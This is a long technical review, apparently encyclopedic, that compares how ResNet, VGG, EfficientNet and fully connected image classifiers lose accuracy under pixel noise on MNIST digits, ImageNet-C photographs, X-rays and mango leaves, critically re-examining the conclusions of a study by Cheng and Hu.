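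Stopping every network at the same accuracy is a sensible way to keep a network from looking more robust just because it was better trained. Cheng and Hu acknowledge that the number of epochs therefore varied between networks, but the falling learning rate limited the effect of the extra epochs. The rates for all the epochs after the first add up to about 0.0011, a ninth of the first epoch's 0.01, so a network that needed ten epochs probably made most of its changes in the first. Despite the common target, the networks still differed in accuracy on clean test digits. EfficientNet-B1's error rate was 1.30%, nearly twice VGG-19's 0.69%.

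Each trained network then classified the test digits at every tenth perturbation step up to 200, under each of the four rules. Cheng and Hu repeated the procedure and averaged the results.

### Accuracy under the four rules

The accuracies below are in per cent.

| Rule | Steps | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50V2 | VGG-19 | EfficientNet-B1 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.20 | 99.30 | 99.31 | 98.70 | 97.12 |
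| White to black | 40 | 87.93 | 93.19 | 97.36 | 92.05 | 87.41 |
| | 100 | 69.01 | 74.05 | 89.35 | 75.44 | 68.27 |
| | 200 | 44.71 | 48.91 | 74.83 | 53.07 | 40.57 |
| Black to white | 40 | 81.59 | 94.26 | 94.51 | 85.99 | 89.07 |
| | 100 | 70.92 | 80.96 | 83.10 | 46.02 | 68.55 |
| | 200 | 51.25 | 55.91 | 62.14 | 13.28 | 39.58 |
| Random inversion | 40 | 81.25 | 93.83 | 93.98 | 87.02 | 87.82 |
| | 100 | 64.19 | 74.35 | 75.48 | 47.75 | 64.16 |
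| | 200 | 30.24 | 36.31 | 36.33 | 17.73 | 31.04 |
| Edge alteration | 40 | 82.31 | 87.38 | 92.98 | 82.63 | 91.88 |
| | 100 | 56.90 | 65.31 | 78.71 | 57.24 | 78.23 |
| | 200 | 39.70 | 56.34 | 73.19 | 48.49 | 60.90 |

VGG-19 comes first in every row with noise, but its margin varies widely. After 200 white-to-black steps, it leads the next network by almost 22 points. After 200 random inversions, it leads ResNet-50V2 by only 0.02 points, or two digits in 10,000, and Cheng and Hu name random inversion as the exception to its lead. After only ten steps, however, ResNet-50V2 is ahead under every rule except white to black. For example, it scores 99.00% after ten black-to-white steps, compared with 98.40% for VGG-19.

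EfficientNet-B1's rank depends heavily on the rule. From 100 steps onwards, it is second under white to black but last under black to white, where it ends at 13.28%. Cheng and Hu write that it scored 20 to 30 points below the next-lowest network under both black to white and random inversion. The gaps in their table are within that range for black to white (22.5 points at 100 steps and 26.3 at 200) but below it for random inversion (16.4 and 12.5 points).

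The fully connected network was a control, and it did better than Cheng and Hu expected. It has the lowest accuracy under white to black, but the second highest under edge alteration from 40 steps on. At ten steps of edge alteration it is still last, at 95.30%, because its accuracy on clean images was lower. After 100 steps it has lost 18.9 points from its clean accuracy, less than the 20.6 points VGG-19 has lost. By 200 steps it has lost 36.2 points and VGG-19 has lost 26.1.

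ResNet-50V2 is more accurate than ResNet-50 at every tabulated dose. Cheng and Hu put the difference at 5 to 10 points. The two networks differ by only 0.1 points on clean digits, but by 4.2 to 16.6 points from 40 steps onwards.

### The shapes of the curves

Cheng and Hu describe EfficientNet-B1's curves as sigmoid, meaning that accuracy falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. They see an inverted sigmoid, with the quick falls at the ends, in ResNet-50's curves under random inversion and black to white. The fully connected network's curves look straight to them. Dividing each loss by the number of steps gives a rough check. These are the percentage points lost per ten steps of black-to-white noise:

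| Network | Steps 0–10 | 10–40 | 40–100 | 100–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50V2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| VGG-19 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Fully connected | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

The descriptions are fairly accurate, though ResNet-50's second quick fall is barely visible. ResNet-50 loses 17.6 points in the first 40 steps, while ResNet-50V2 loses 5.0. Over the remaining 160 steps, ResNet-50 loses less (30.3 points, against 38.4 for ResNet-50V2). All of ResNet-50V2's advantage under this rule therefore comes from the first few dozen white specks.

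Convolutional networks, like fully connected ones, can lose accuracy almost linearly. In *MNIST pixel attacks with Pytorch*, Trencseni (2019) turned up to 19 random pixels per digit white and tested a small convolutional network with about 99% clean accuracy. The nearly linear decline surprised him because he had expected the network to cope up to some point and then break down. However, the decline may look linear only because he tested a small range of pixel counts, since almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range.

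The fully connected network's line may likewise be the middle of a longer S-shaped curve. Accuracy has to level off near 10%, and this network is still at 31% or more after 200 steps, whereas EfficientNet-B1 has almost reached 10% under black to white. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits in a hundred small increments and measured the error of a fully connected network with three hidden layers. They modelled the rise in error with a Gompertz function, which is also S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. Their error measure uses the predicted probabilities, so their curve isn't directly comparable with accuracy curves.

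The steep middle section of EfficientNet's accuracy curve also appears in another study. Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, tested EfficientNets B0 to B7 on photographs with increasing Gaussian noise. Accuracy dropped sharply at about the same noise level for all eight models, and more sharply for the larger ones.

### Foreground and background

VGG-19 and EfficientNet-B1 do worse when black pixels are turned white than when white pixels are turned black. Cheng and Hu take this to mean that the two networks may rely more on a digit's background than on its foreground, while the other three rely on both about equally. They call the result counter-intuitive because people recognise a digit by its stroke.

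The claim depends on the number of corruption steps. After 40 steps, ResNet-50 has the largest gap of the five architectures in favour of white to black, at 6.3 points. After 200 steps, it has a gap of 6.5 points in the opposite direction.

A bigger problem is that the two rules change different numbers of pixels. Two hundred black-to-white steps whiten 200 background pixels, but 200 white-to-black steps change only about 111 to 150 foreground pixels. It is fairer to compare accuracy after 200 white-to-black steps with accuracy after 100 to 150 black-to-white steps. The figures for 150 steps are midpoints between the published values at 100 and 200.

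| Network | White to black, 200 steps | Black to white, 100 steps | Black to white, about 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.7 | 70.9 | 61.1 |
| ResNet-50V2 | 48.9 | 81.0 | 68.4 |
| VGG-19 | 74.8 | 83.1 | 72.6 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 29.7 |
| Fully connected | 40.6 | 68.6 | 54.1 |

Corrupting pixels in the stroke hurts both ResNets and the fully connected network more than corrupting the same number in the background, by at least 13 points. VGG-19 is about equally sensitive to both, and only EfficientNet-B1 is clearly more sensitive to the background.

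Even for EfficientNet-B1, sensitivity to specks is weak evidence that the network relies on background information. A white speck on black can produce the same filter response as a small piece of a stroke, so the network may fail because it processes specks as foreground. This is nearly the opposite of what Cheng and Hu suggest.

*Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) also compares corruptions that change images by unequal amounts. It simulates faulty camera pixels by changing one to five pixels per image. On MNIST, hot pixels, fixed at full brightness, lowered accuracy by roughly 45%, and stuck pixels, fixed at a random brightness, lowered it by roughly 30%. Dead pixels, fixed at black, caused no comparable decline, but four-fifths of an average MNIST digit is already black, so a dead pixel usually changes nothing. The 45% loss is also far larger than any in Cheng and Hu's results,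 where no network lost more than 3.5 points after ten white specks. Results from two experiments on the same digits with similar noise can evidently differ by far more than results from the architectures within either experiment.

### Networks of different depth

In a second experiment, Cheng and Hu compared ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, and published the results as curves without a table. Under random inversion, which turns white pixels black and black pixels white, ResNet-34 lost much of its accuracy in roughly the first 50 steps, while ResNet-50 held up. They interpret this as a threshold depth that a network must reach to withstand light noise. ResNet-101 brought little further benefit. Under edge alteration they saw no such threshold, and each deeper network did notably better than the one before. They concluded that greater depth and more parameters help, with diminishing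 returns.

However, the step from 34 to 50 layers changes the block type as well as the depth. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use a basic block of two 3×3 convolutions, while ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 use a three-layer bottleneck block with a single 3×3 convolution. The parameter counts here assume ten output classes.

| Network | Residual blocks | 3×3 convolutions in the blocks | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
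| ResNet-18 | 8 basic | 16 | 11 million |
| ResNet-34 | 16 basic | 32 | 21 million |
| ResNet-50 | 16 bottleneck | 16 | 24 million |
| ResNet-101 | 33 bottleneck | 33 | 43 million |

ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have the same number of blocks. ResNet-50 has 16 more layers because each of its blocks has three convolutions instead of two. It has half as many 3×3 convolutions, and each block's output is four times as wide, but it has only about a tenth more parameters.

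Under three of the rules, the jump came between 34 and 50 layers, where the block type changes from basic to bottleneck. If depth or parameter count were responsible for the threshold, one would expect the large gains between 18 and 34 layers or between 50 and 101, because each of those steps roughly doubles both the blocks and the parameters while keeping the block type the same. The change of block is at least as good an explanation, and building a 34-layer network from bottleneck blocks or a 50-layer one from basic blocks would test it. The edge results are better evidence for depth, because every increase in depth helped there.

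The result could also be due to chance. If depth had no effect and robustness depended only on luck in training, then with one trained network per depth, the two shallow networks would still both finish below the two deep ones one time in six. Agreement between the three rules would add little evidence against chance, because all three were applied to the same four networks.

The first experiment does not support a general rule that deeper networks withstand corruption better. VGG-19, with 19 layers of weights, stays accurate for longer than both 50-layer ResNets. At 40 steps, ResNet-50, which is supposed to have passed the threshold for light noise, is less accurate than all four other networks under three rules, including one with a single hidden layer, and second to last under the fourth. The threshold therefore describes, at most, how ResNets compare with each other. The fully connected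 network has fewer than half as many parameters as ResNet-50 but is 21 points more accurate after 200 edge changes, which counts against Cheng and Hu's inference that edge noise calls for more parameters.

Cheng and Hu caution that MNIST is a very simple task. They suspect that on harder images the threshold would disappear and ResNet-101 would outperform ResNet-50, but they did not test this.

### Residual against non-residual designs

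Cheng and Hu also conclude that non-residual networks outperform residual ones "when standardized for complexity", but they did not match the networks for parameters, depth or computation. The usual parameter counts do not apply to 56-pixel digits with ten classes. If VGG-19 kept its two hidden layers of 4,096 units, it had about 39 million parameters. Each ResNet-50 had about 24 million, the fully connected network 9.9 million and EfficientNet-B1 about 6.6 million.

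Network size does not consistently predict accuracy. After 200 black-to-white steps, the networks rank in the same order by accuracy as by parameter count, apart from the two ResNets, whose counts are nearly equal. From that row alone, EfficientNet-B1's collapse could be due to its size as easily as to its skip connections. In the white-to-black rows, however, the smallest network ranks second after both 100 and 200 steps, which counts against size as the explanation.

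Comparing each non-residual network in the table with the three residual ones, at three doses under four rules, gives 36 comparisons per network. VGG-19 wins all 36. The fully connected network wins 18: nine of twelve against EfficientNet-B1, six against ResNet-50 and three against ResNet-50V2. The table therefore supports the claim about non-residual designs only for VGG-19.

ResNet-50V2 also fits the claim poorly. It has as many skip connections as ResNet-50, yet it is 12.7 points more accurate after 40 black-to-white steps and within 0.3 points of VGG-19. Cheng and Hu suggest this is because the residual branches of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B1 begin with a layer of weights, whereas those of ResNet-50V2 begin with batch normalisation and a rectifier. They may be right, but then the weakness comes from the order of layers inside a block, and a designer could fix it without removing skip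 connections. The explanation also doesn't account for why EfficientNet-B1 finishes 38 points below ResNet-50 under black-to-white corruption.

VGG-19 differs from the residual networks in many other ways, including its first layers and its pooling, and the original version has no batch normalisation. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) links noise robustness to such design choices, including pooling.

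Skip connections may even help against a different sort of noise. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) covers networks whose own arithmetic is noisy, as it can be on analogue hardware. On CIFAR-10, the midpoint noise level, a measure of how much noise a network tolerates, was 0.494 for ResNet-18 and 0.154 for VGG-11, a shallower relative of VGG-19. Skip connections are the likely reason, according to the paper. This does not refute Cheng and Hu, because noise that enters at every layer is a different problem from noise in the image, but it weakens the case for a general rule against skip connections.

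### Small digits in networks built for photographs

Cheng and Hu used default versions of networks designed for images of about 224 pixels a side. At 56 pixels, the grids inside the networks become tiny. ResNet-50's stem reduces the image to 14×14 before the first residual block, and the last blocks work on a 2×2 grid, which is smaller than their 3×3 filters. EfficientNet-B1 also ends at 2×2.

VGG-19 eventually shrinks its grids even further, from 56 to 28, 14, 7, 3 and finally 1, but it does so more slowly. Its first two convolutional layers work on the full 56×56 grid and the next two on 28×28. Its first fully connected layer receives only 512 values here, which cuts that layer from 103 million weights to about 2 million. This leaves about half of the network's weights in fully connected layers.

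The small input therefore affects the families unequally, and some of VGG-19's lead may come from keeping a fine grid through more of its layers. Enlarging the digits to 224 pixels would give every network the grids its designers intended, but each altered MNIST pixel would become an 8×8 square, so the corruption would hardly be pixel noise. Testing both sizes would show how much the ranking depends on input size.

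### One training run or several

Every accuracy in the table is an average, and its reliability depends on what changed between runs. Cheng and Hu write that they repeated the process four times, but their captions give a sample size of five. Both numbers are correct if the four repeats followed a first run. Cheng and Hu never state whether they retrained the networks between runs, but they describe testing networks that were already trained, which suggests that only the noise changed.

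If the averaged runs differed only in their noise, averaging removed only a small source of error. With 10,000 test digits, corrupting a different random set of pixels typically changes a network's accuracy by half a percentage point or less. Retraining the same architecture from different random starting weights can change its robustness much more, and averaging over noise does not reduce that variation.

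*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) compares two copies of a small convolutional network trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 2 in black-and-white images of 16×16 pixels. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights, and reached similar test accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. The networks were small enough for the experimenters to calculate exactly the fewest pixels that had to be flipped to change each answer. On the test digits, the average was 4.47 pixels for one copy and 2.61 for the other, a 70% difference due to the seed alone. Averaged over every possible 16×16 image, most of which look nothing like digits, it was 11.77 and 3.62. These are worst-case flips on tiny networks, so the figures don't carry over to random noise on ResNet-50.

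Later studies of noisy digits have reported repeated runs more carefully. *Noisy Learning for Neural ODEs Acts as a Robustness Locus Widening* (2022) trains each model with three seeds, tests each trained copy on three runs of simulated corruption, and reports the mean of the nine results. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) plots a ResNet-18's accuracy on noisy MNIST with error bars over seven seeds.

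Without such error bars, we can judge whether a gap is real only by its size. ResNet-50V2 trails VGG-19 by 0.25 points after 40 black-to-white steps, which is too small a gap to mean anything. EfficientNet-B1 trails the next network by 26 points after 200 steps, and VGG-19 leads by 22 points under white-to-black corruption. Both of these gaps are probably real, at least for networks trained this way.

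The condition about training matters. In *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark of corrupted digits, a convolutional network with ordinary training scored 95.20% under impulse noise, while three trained to resist attacks scored between 50% and 57%. That gap is wider than almost any between Cheng and Hu's architectures.

### Later comparisons on digits

No one appears to have published a direct replication with the same four rules. The nearest later comparison is in *RECAP* (Zhang, 2026), which mainly studies another kind of classifier. Zhang trained a fully connected network with 500 hidden units, a ResNet-18 and an AlexNet-based classifier on clean MNIST digits, then tested them on digits with ImageNet-C's corruptions. The scores below are relative corruption errors for the three types of noise, with AlexNet as the reference; lower is better.

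| Network | Clean error (%) | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.9 | 56 | 77 | 31 |
| Fully connected | 1.9 | 41 | 10 | 29 |

Cheng and Hu were surprised by how well a simple fully connected network copes, and this result supports their finding. The network's advantage is large for shot noise, whose strength depends on a pixel's brightness, and almost zero for impulse noise, which is the closest of the three to random pixel inversion. ResNet-18's error on clean images is a point lower, so it may well make fewer total errors under impulse noise.

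AlexNet, which has no skip connections, lost more accuracy than ResNet-18 under all three types of noise, so Zhang's results don't support blaming skip connections. The comparison isn't clean, because AlexNet's convolutional layers were pretrained on ImageNet and only its other layers were trained on digits.

*Adversarial Robustness of Different Network Structures For DS 4440*, a student project by Pogrebitskiy and Wyant, also compared a fully connected network, a VGG and a ResNet on MNIST, but used adversarial perturbations instead of random noise. Under the strongest attacks they tried, the ResNet kept 41.6% accuracy, the VGG 22.5% and the fully connected network 19.0%. VGG's lead over ResNet on Cheng and Hu's digits evidently does not hold for every way of changing pixels.

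Cheng and Hu wrote that test accuracy cannot show why a network fails and that establishing causes would take more work. They proposed adding a measure of the network's confidence and called for experiments that change one component at a time, including skip connections, width and image resolution. Their ranking does not hold for photographs. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), even ResNet-18 has a lower mean corruption error than VGG-19, 84.7 against 88.9.

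## The same families compared on photographs and other images

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 is more accurate than VGG-19 under all three kinds of noise in the standard benchmark, although VGG-19 led on digits. EfficientNet, which did badly when white specks appeared around a digit, tolerates about twice as much random recolouring as ResNet-50 on photographs. VGG leads again in several studies of smaller image collections, including X-rays and mango leaves, but in some of them the experimenters prepared the networks so differently that this could explain much of the gap.

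### VGG's lead in the early comparisons

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks already trained on ImageNet on 10,000 validation images, ten from each category. They added Gaussian noise to the images by changing every colour value of every pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. The noise's standard deviation rose from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, on a scale from 0 to 255. They also tested blur, low contrast and two kinds of compression.

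Of the four networks, VGG-16, which has three fewer convolutional layers than VGG-19, was the most accurate and the most resilient. Under noise, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, a deep network that applies filters of several sizes side by side, lost accuracy more slowly than the other two, which have only five convolutional layers. When the noise had a standard deviation of 90, average accuracy was below 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily.

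One of the two networks that declined faster was VGG-CNN-S, which has little in common with VGG-16 despite the similar name. It starts with 7×7 filters and has 102 million parameters. GoogLeNet declined more slowly with only 7 million, so the number of parameters can't explain the difference. Dodge and Karam suggested that depth gives a network more capacity to learn features that noise doesn't affect. However, they compared raw accuracies, so part of VGG-16's lead may come from its higher accuracy on clean images. They also didn't test a ResNet.

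Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures*, tested ResNet-50, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception v3 (a successor to GoogLeNet) and MobileNet. They built one dataset of 12,000 printed digits in random colours, sizes and rotations, pasted onto patches of photographs. Their second dataset has 6,899 photographs in eight classes, such as cats, cars and fruit. They started all five networks from ImageNet weights, then trained them on the new images without noise.

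Under Gaussian noise, the two VGG networks kept their accuracy better than the other three. On the printed digits, they also withstood blur better than ResNet-50 and Inception v3. Roy and colleagues noted that VGG is shallower than the other networks and argued that adding depth in the usual way makes a network less robust, which is nearly the opposite of what Dodge and Karam concluded. A VGG network did best in both studies, but it was deep compared with the other networks in Dodge and Karam's study and shallow compared with those in Roy and colleagues'.

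Salt-and-pepper noise greatly reduced MobileNet's accuracy, but this result may not apply to EfficientNet, even though MobileNet consists mostly of depthwise and 1×1 convolutions, which EfficientNet's blocks also use. The MobileNet tested had 55.7 million trainable parameters, compared with about 4 million in its usual form. Roy and colleagues presumably attached large fully connected layers, which may be partly responsible for the drop in accuracy.

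### A capsule network and the effect of shrinking the image

The most robust network in the study was a capsule network. It arranges its units in small groups called capsules, each of which outputs a vector that describes a feature, including properties such as its tilt. The network has no max pooling, and a procedure called dynamic routing determines how much each capsule contributes to those in the next layer. On images without salt-and-pepper noise, it was slightly less accurate than the other networks. Once the noise had replaced 20% of the pixels, it was the most accurate, and it stayed robust up to 80%.

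The capsule network's smaller input size may explain this result more simply than its capsules do. Roy and colleagues added the noise before resizing the image to fit each network. The capsule network took images of 104×104 pixels, while the others took images of 224 to 299 pixels a side. Shrinking an image from 256 to 104 pixels a side merges about six pixels into each new one. If the resizing method averages them, the standard deviation of independent noise falls by a factor of about 2.5 before the network receives the image.

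Two other experiments in the study fit the idea that image size explains much of the capsule network's lead. In the first, Roy and colleagues combined most of VGG-19's convolutional layers with capsules in a network that took 256-pixel images. It reached 99.83% on the clean photographs, about 6 points more than the basic capsule network, but in almost every test it was more sensitive to damage than both that network and VGG-19. They attributed this to its depth, though the larger input could have had the same effect. In the second, they put a fixed averaging filter in front of each network before training it. VGG-19's accuracy fell by about 6% on clean images and rose by as much as 68% on noisy ones. Since a plain averaging filter had such a large effect, a difference in image size could plausibly have one too.

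### ImageNet-C reverses the order

Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C gives the most direct comparison of VGG and ResNet on photographs. All the networks below were trained only on clean ImageNet images. The score is the corruption error for impulse noise, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, and lower scores are better. AlexNet's average error under impulse noise was 92.3%, so the scores can be converted into approximate accuracies.

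| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Impulse noise score | Accuracy under impulse noise (%) | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 100 | 8 | 49 | 14 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 100 | 8 | 61 | 11 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 95 | 12 | 60 | 17 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2 | 88 | 19 | 56 | 25 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 91 | 16 | 54 | 23 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 83 | 23 | 52 | 31 |

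ResNet-50 is the most accurate of the six under impulse noise, and ResNet-18 beats the original VGG-19 despite its lower clean accuracy. These two ResNets and the two VGG-19s rank in the same order under Gaussian and shot noise. VGG-19 also loses more points than either ResNet, so its lower clean accuracy does not explain why it trails ResNet-50. Batch normalisation accounts for more than half of the 12-point gap between the scores of VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

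Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. They based this on relative mCE, which counts only the errors that corruption adds. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7, well below AlexNet's 100, but its relative mCE is 105.0. ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors on corrupted images mostly because it makes far fewer errors even without corruption. It loses about as much accuracy to corruption as AlexNet does, or slightly more. VGG-19 did worse than both, with a relative mCE of 122.9.

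The conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the number of accuracy points lost. AlexNet's clean accuracy is only 56.5%, and impulse noise lowers it by 49 points. A network that is nearly always wrong can't get much worse, so this measure understates the damage. Under impulse noise, ResNet-50 keeps 31% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet keeps 14%, so ResNet-50 does better by that measure. The average also hides large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50's relative score is 62 for brightness changes, between 104 and 107 for the three kinds of noise, and 146 for elastic distortion.

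Other networks in the same study did improve on AlexNet by the stricter measure, relative mCE. ResNeXt-50, which splits the 3×3 convolution in each ResNet block into parallel groups, scored 88.6. DenseNet-121, which feeds each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, scored 92.8. DenseNet-121 also had a lower mCE than ResNet-50 (73.4 against 76.7), even though it made more errors on clean images. DenseNets have more shortcuts between layers than ResNets do, so these results are some evidence against Cheng and Hu's view that such connections spread noise.

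Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that VGG networks could match or beat ResNets on their second benchmark, ImageNet-P, which measures how often a network's answer changes when an image is altered very slightly. VGG-19's answers changed less often than ResNet-18's overall, mainly because they were more stable when the picture was shifted, rotated or resized. VGG-19 had no advantage under mild Gaussian noise, where both networks' answers changed about 18% of the time, compared with 14% for ResNet-50.

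These results are from 2019 and concern ordinary versions of each network. Kim and colleagues have since found that replacing the max pooling in a ResNet's stem with average pooling makes it more robust to noise, so comparisons with ResNet-50 depend on which version is tested.

### EfficientNet on photographs

Swingler's 2022 experiment is the closest counterpart on photographs to Cheng and Hu's digit test, because it also applies simple changes repeatedly. He tested ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Inception v3, all with their standard weights, on photographs altered by 14 operators at 30 levels each. The table gives the percentage of pixels that had changed when accuracy fell to 50%, for the operators that work on individual pixels or small patches.

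| Change | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels get a random colour | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Random pairs of pixels swap places | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Black lines one pixel wide | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| White lines one pixel wide | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Small black boxes | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Neighbouring pixels swap places | 56 | 56 | 78 |

Inception v3 tolerated three times as much recolouring as ResNet-50. Each level recoloured 2% of the pixels, and the thresholds were four levels for ResNet-50, eight for EfficientNet-B0 and twelve for Inception v3, so an error of one level would not change the order. EfficientNet-B0 tolerated slightly more small black boxes than Inception v3. It was the least tolerant of blurring across the whole image, with accuracy falling to 50% after two passes, compared with four for ResNet-50 and five for Inception v3. All three networks were most sensitive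 to changes that add sharp detail in scattered places. Swapping neighbouring pixels does far less harm than swapping pixels across the picture, probably because adjacent pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours.

Swingler chose the networks as illustrations and wrote that the paper was not meant to rank them. He used 590 photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly before any damage, so ResNet-50 started at 100%, while the other two could have started lower. This selection favours ResNet-50, so it can't explain why ResNet-50 failed first. A more serious limitation is that the photographs came from ImageNet's training set. The networks had already learned the answers to these images, and their accuracy may fall at a different rate on new ones.

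For the digit images, linear interpolation between Cheng and Hu's published accuracies suggests that random inversion halves ResNet-50's accuracy after about 142 steps, when about 15% of the digit's pixels are inverted, and EfficientNet-B1's after about 97 steps, when about 11% are. The roughly comparable shares on photographs are 8% for ResNet-50 and 16% for EfficientNet-B0, so the order of the two families reverses.

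EfficientNet also does better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) gives an mCE of 74.8 for ResNet-50, 70.7 for EfficientNet-B0 and 65.1 for EfficientNet-B1, the version in the digit study. The largest version, B7, scored 59.4. These are averages over all 15 corruptions and don't show how the networks fared on noise alone. The EfficientNets, unlike ResNet-50, were also trained with AutoAugment, which distorts the training images by operations such as rotation and shearing. The gap of almost 10 points between B1 and ResNet-50 therefore partly reflects the difference in training.

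*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by training 49 architectures with the same settings. On ImageNet-C, the best five were ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101 (a ResNet with more channels), ResNet-152, ResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3. None of the five EfficientNets tested was among them, but their smaller size may explain this, since the largest, B4, has 19 million parameters, far fewer than any of the top five. EfficientNet-B4 did come first on a test of small differences in how software decodes and resizes images.

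RepVGG-B3's fifth place is interesting because the study did not include the original VGG. During training, a RepVGG layer has parallel branches, some of which are skip connections that pass their input on. After training, the branches merge into a single 3×3 convolution, so the network that classifies the test images is a plain stack of layers much like VGG. A network without skip connections at test time can evidently compete with large ResNets on corrupted photographs, at least if it had them during training.

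Within the EfficientNet family, size affects the shape of the accuracy curve more than the noise level at which accuracy collapses. Seidler and Abel found that B0 to B7 all fail at about the same noise level. They also trained much smaller EfficientNets, starting at about 10,000 parameters, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The range of noise over which accuracy collapsed narrowed roughly as the parameter count to the power −0.27, so the drop is almost twice as abrupt in a network ten times the size. A large EfficientNet can therefore have a much better average score than a small one and still fail at the same noise level.

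### Two kinds of damage at once

Real images often have more than one defect. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (Dai and Berleant, 2021) combined salt-and-pepper noise with either Gaussian noise or a rotation of up to 60 degrees, and applied each pair in both orders. Including single corruptions and a clean set, the test data comprised 69 versions of a CIFAR-10 test set, each with 500 images. The percentages below are accuracies for networks that Dai and Berleant fine-tuned only on clean images.

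| Network | Clean images | Mean over all 69 sets | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.08 | 85.25 | 83.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.18 | 88.56 | 85.46 |
| VGG-19 | 94.92 | 91.13 | 86.38 |

VGG-19 has the highest accuracy in every column, but its accuracy varies most from set to set. Its standard deviation is 3.98% of its mean, compared with 2.56% for ResNet-50. From clean images to the average set, VGG-19 loses 3.8 points and ResNet-50 loses 2.6. On the worst sets, the two networks are less than a point apart, which is smaller than the standard error of each accuracy (about 1.5 points with 500 images).

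The training images also affected accuracy. Dai and Berleant repeated the fine-tuning with eight different sets of corrupted images. With every set, ResNet-50's mean accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points and AlexNet's rose, which put ResNet-50 behind AlexNet. VGG-19 ranked first with seven of the eight sets.

Dai and Berleant's accuracies are surprisingly high for such heavy damage. *HOLE* (2025), a study of how networks represent images internally, tested ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and found that salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of the pixels reduced its accuracy from 89.5% to 10.0%, which is chance level for ten classes. The ResNet-50 that Dai and Berleant fine-tuned on clean images never fell below 85%, even in tests that combined 20% salt-and-pepper noise with a second corruption. This 75-point difference is many times larger than any gap between their three networks. Some difference in preparation must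 explain it, perhaps whether the noise was added before or after CIFAR-10's tiny images were enlarged. Accuracies from separate studies are therefore unreliable for ranking networks, even when the dataset and the stated noise match.

### X-rays and mango leaves

VGG's largest lead comes from medical images. *Pre-trained Under Noise* (Hoover, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) adapted ImageNet versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2-S, a later member of the EfficientNet family, to decide whether an X-ray shows a fracture. All three scored above 95% on clean images. At a Gaussian noise level of 0.001, VGG-16 scored 83.79%, while the other two each scored 47.04%.

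Two different networks rarely have exactly the same accuracy unless both give the same answer to every image. Hoover and colleagues did find that the more complex networks often failed by no longer detecting any fractures. The noise that caused this was very mild. If 0.001 is the variance on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, as is usual, the standard deviation is about 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Dodge and Karam's weakest noise was stronger than that. ResNet-50's accuracy had already fallen from 88.93% to 48.81% at a level of 0.00005, a standard deviation of less than two steps.

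Hoover and colleagues blamed skip connections and compound scaling, but they had also trained the networks differently. They unfroze parts of each network until its accuracy passed 95%. For VGG-16, retraining the final classification layers was enough, so its convolutional filters kept their ImageNet weights. For ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2-S, they also retrained later convolutional layers on clean X-rays. Those layers may have come to depend on fine detail that even faint noise destroys. Training all three networks the same way would show how much of the gap remains. They also trained a small network from scratch, with four convolutional blocks and no skip connections. Its accuracy declined gradually, like VGG-16's, but had also dropped to 50% at the 0.001 level.

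For mango leaf photographs, the ranking of the architectures depends on how severe the corruption is. *From Code to Field* (de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) applied 19 corruptions at five severity levels to 4,000 photographs of healthy and diseased leaves in eight classes. The study compared VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Xception (built from depthwise and 1×1 convolutions) and LCNN, a small network designed for this task.

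At the lowest severity, the two ResNets had the worst results for most corruptions, but they declined more gradually than VGG-16 and Xception as severity increased. Xception was nearly perfect on clean leaves but did badly under noise. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.07 over the five levels of impulse noise, compared with about 0.31 for the ResNets, 0.46 for VGG-16 and 0.51 for LCNN. Xception would therefore look better than the ResNets in a test of mild damage but worse in a test of strong noise.

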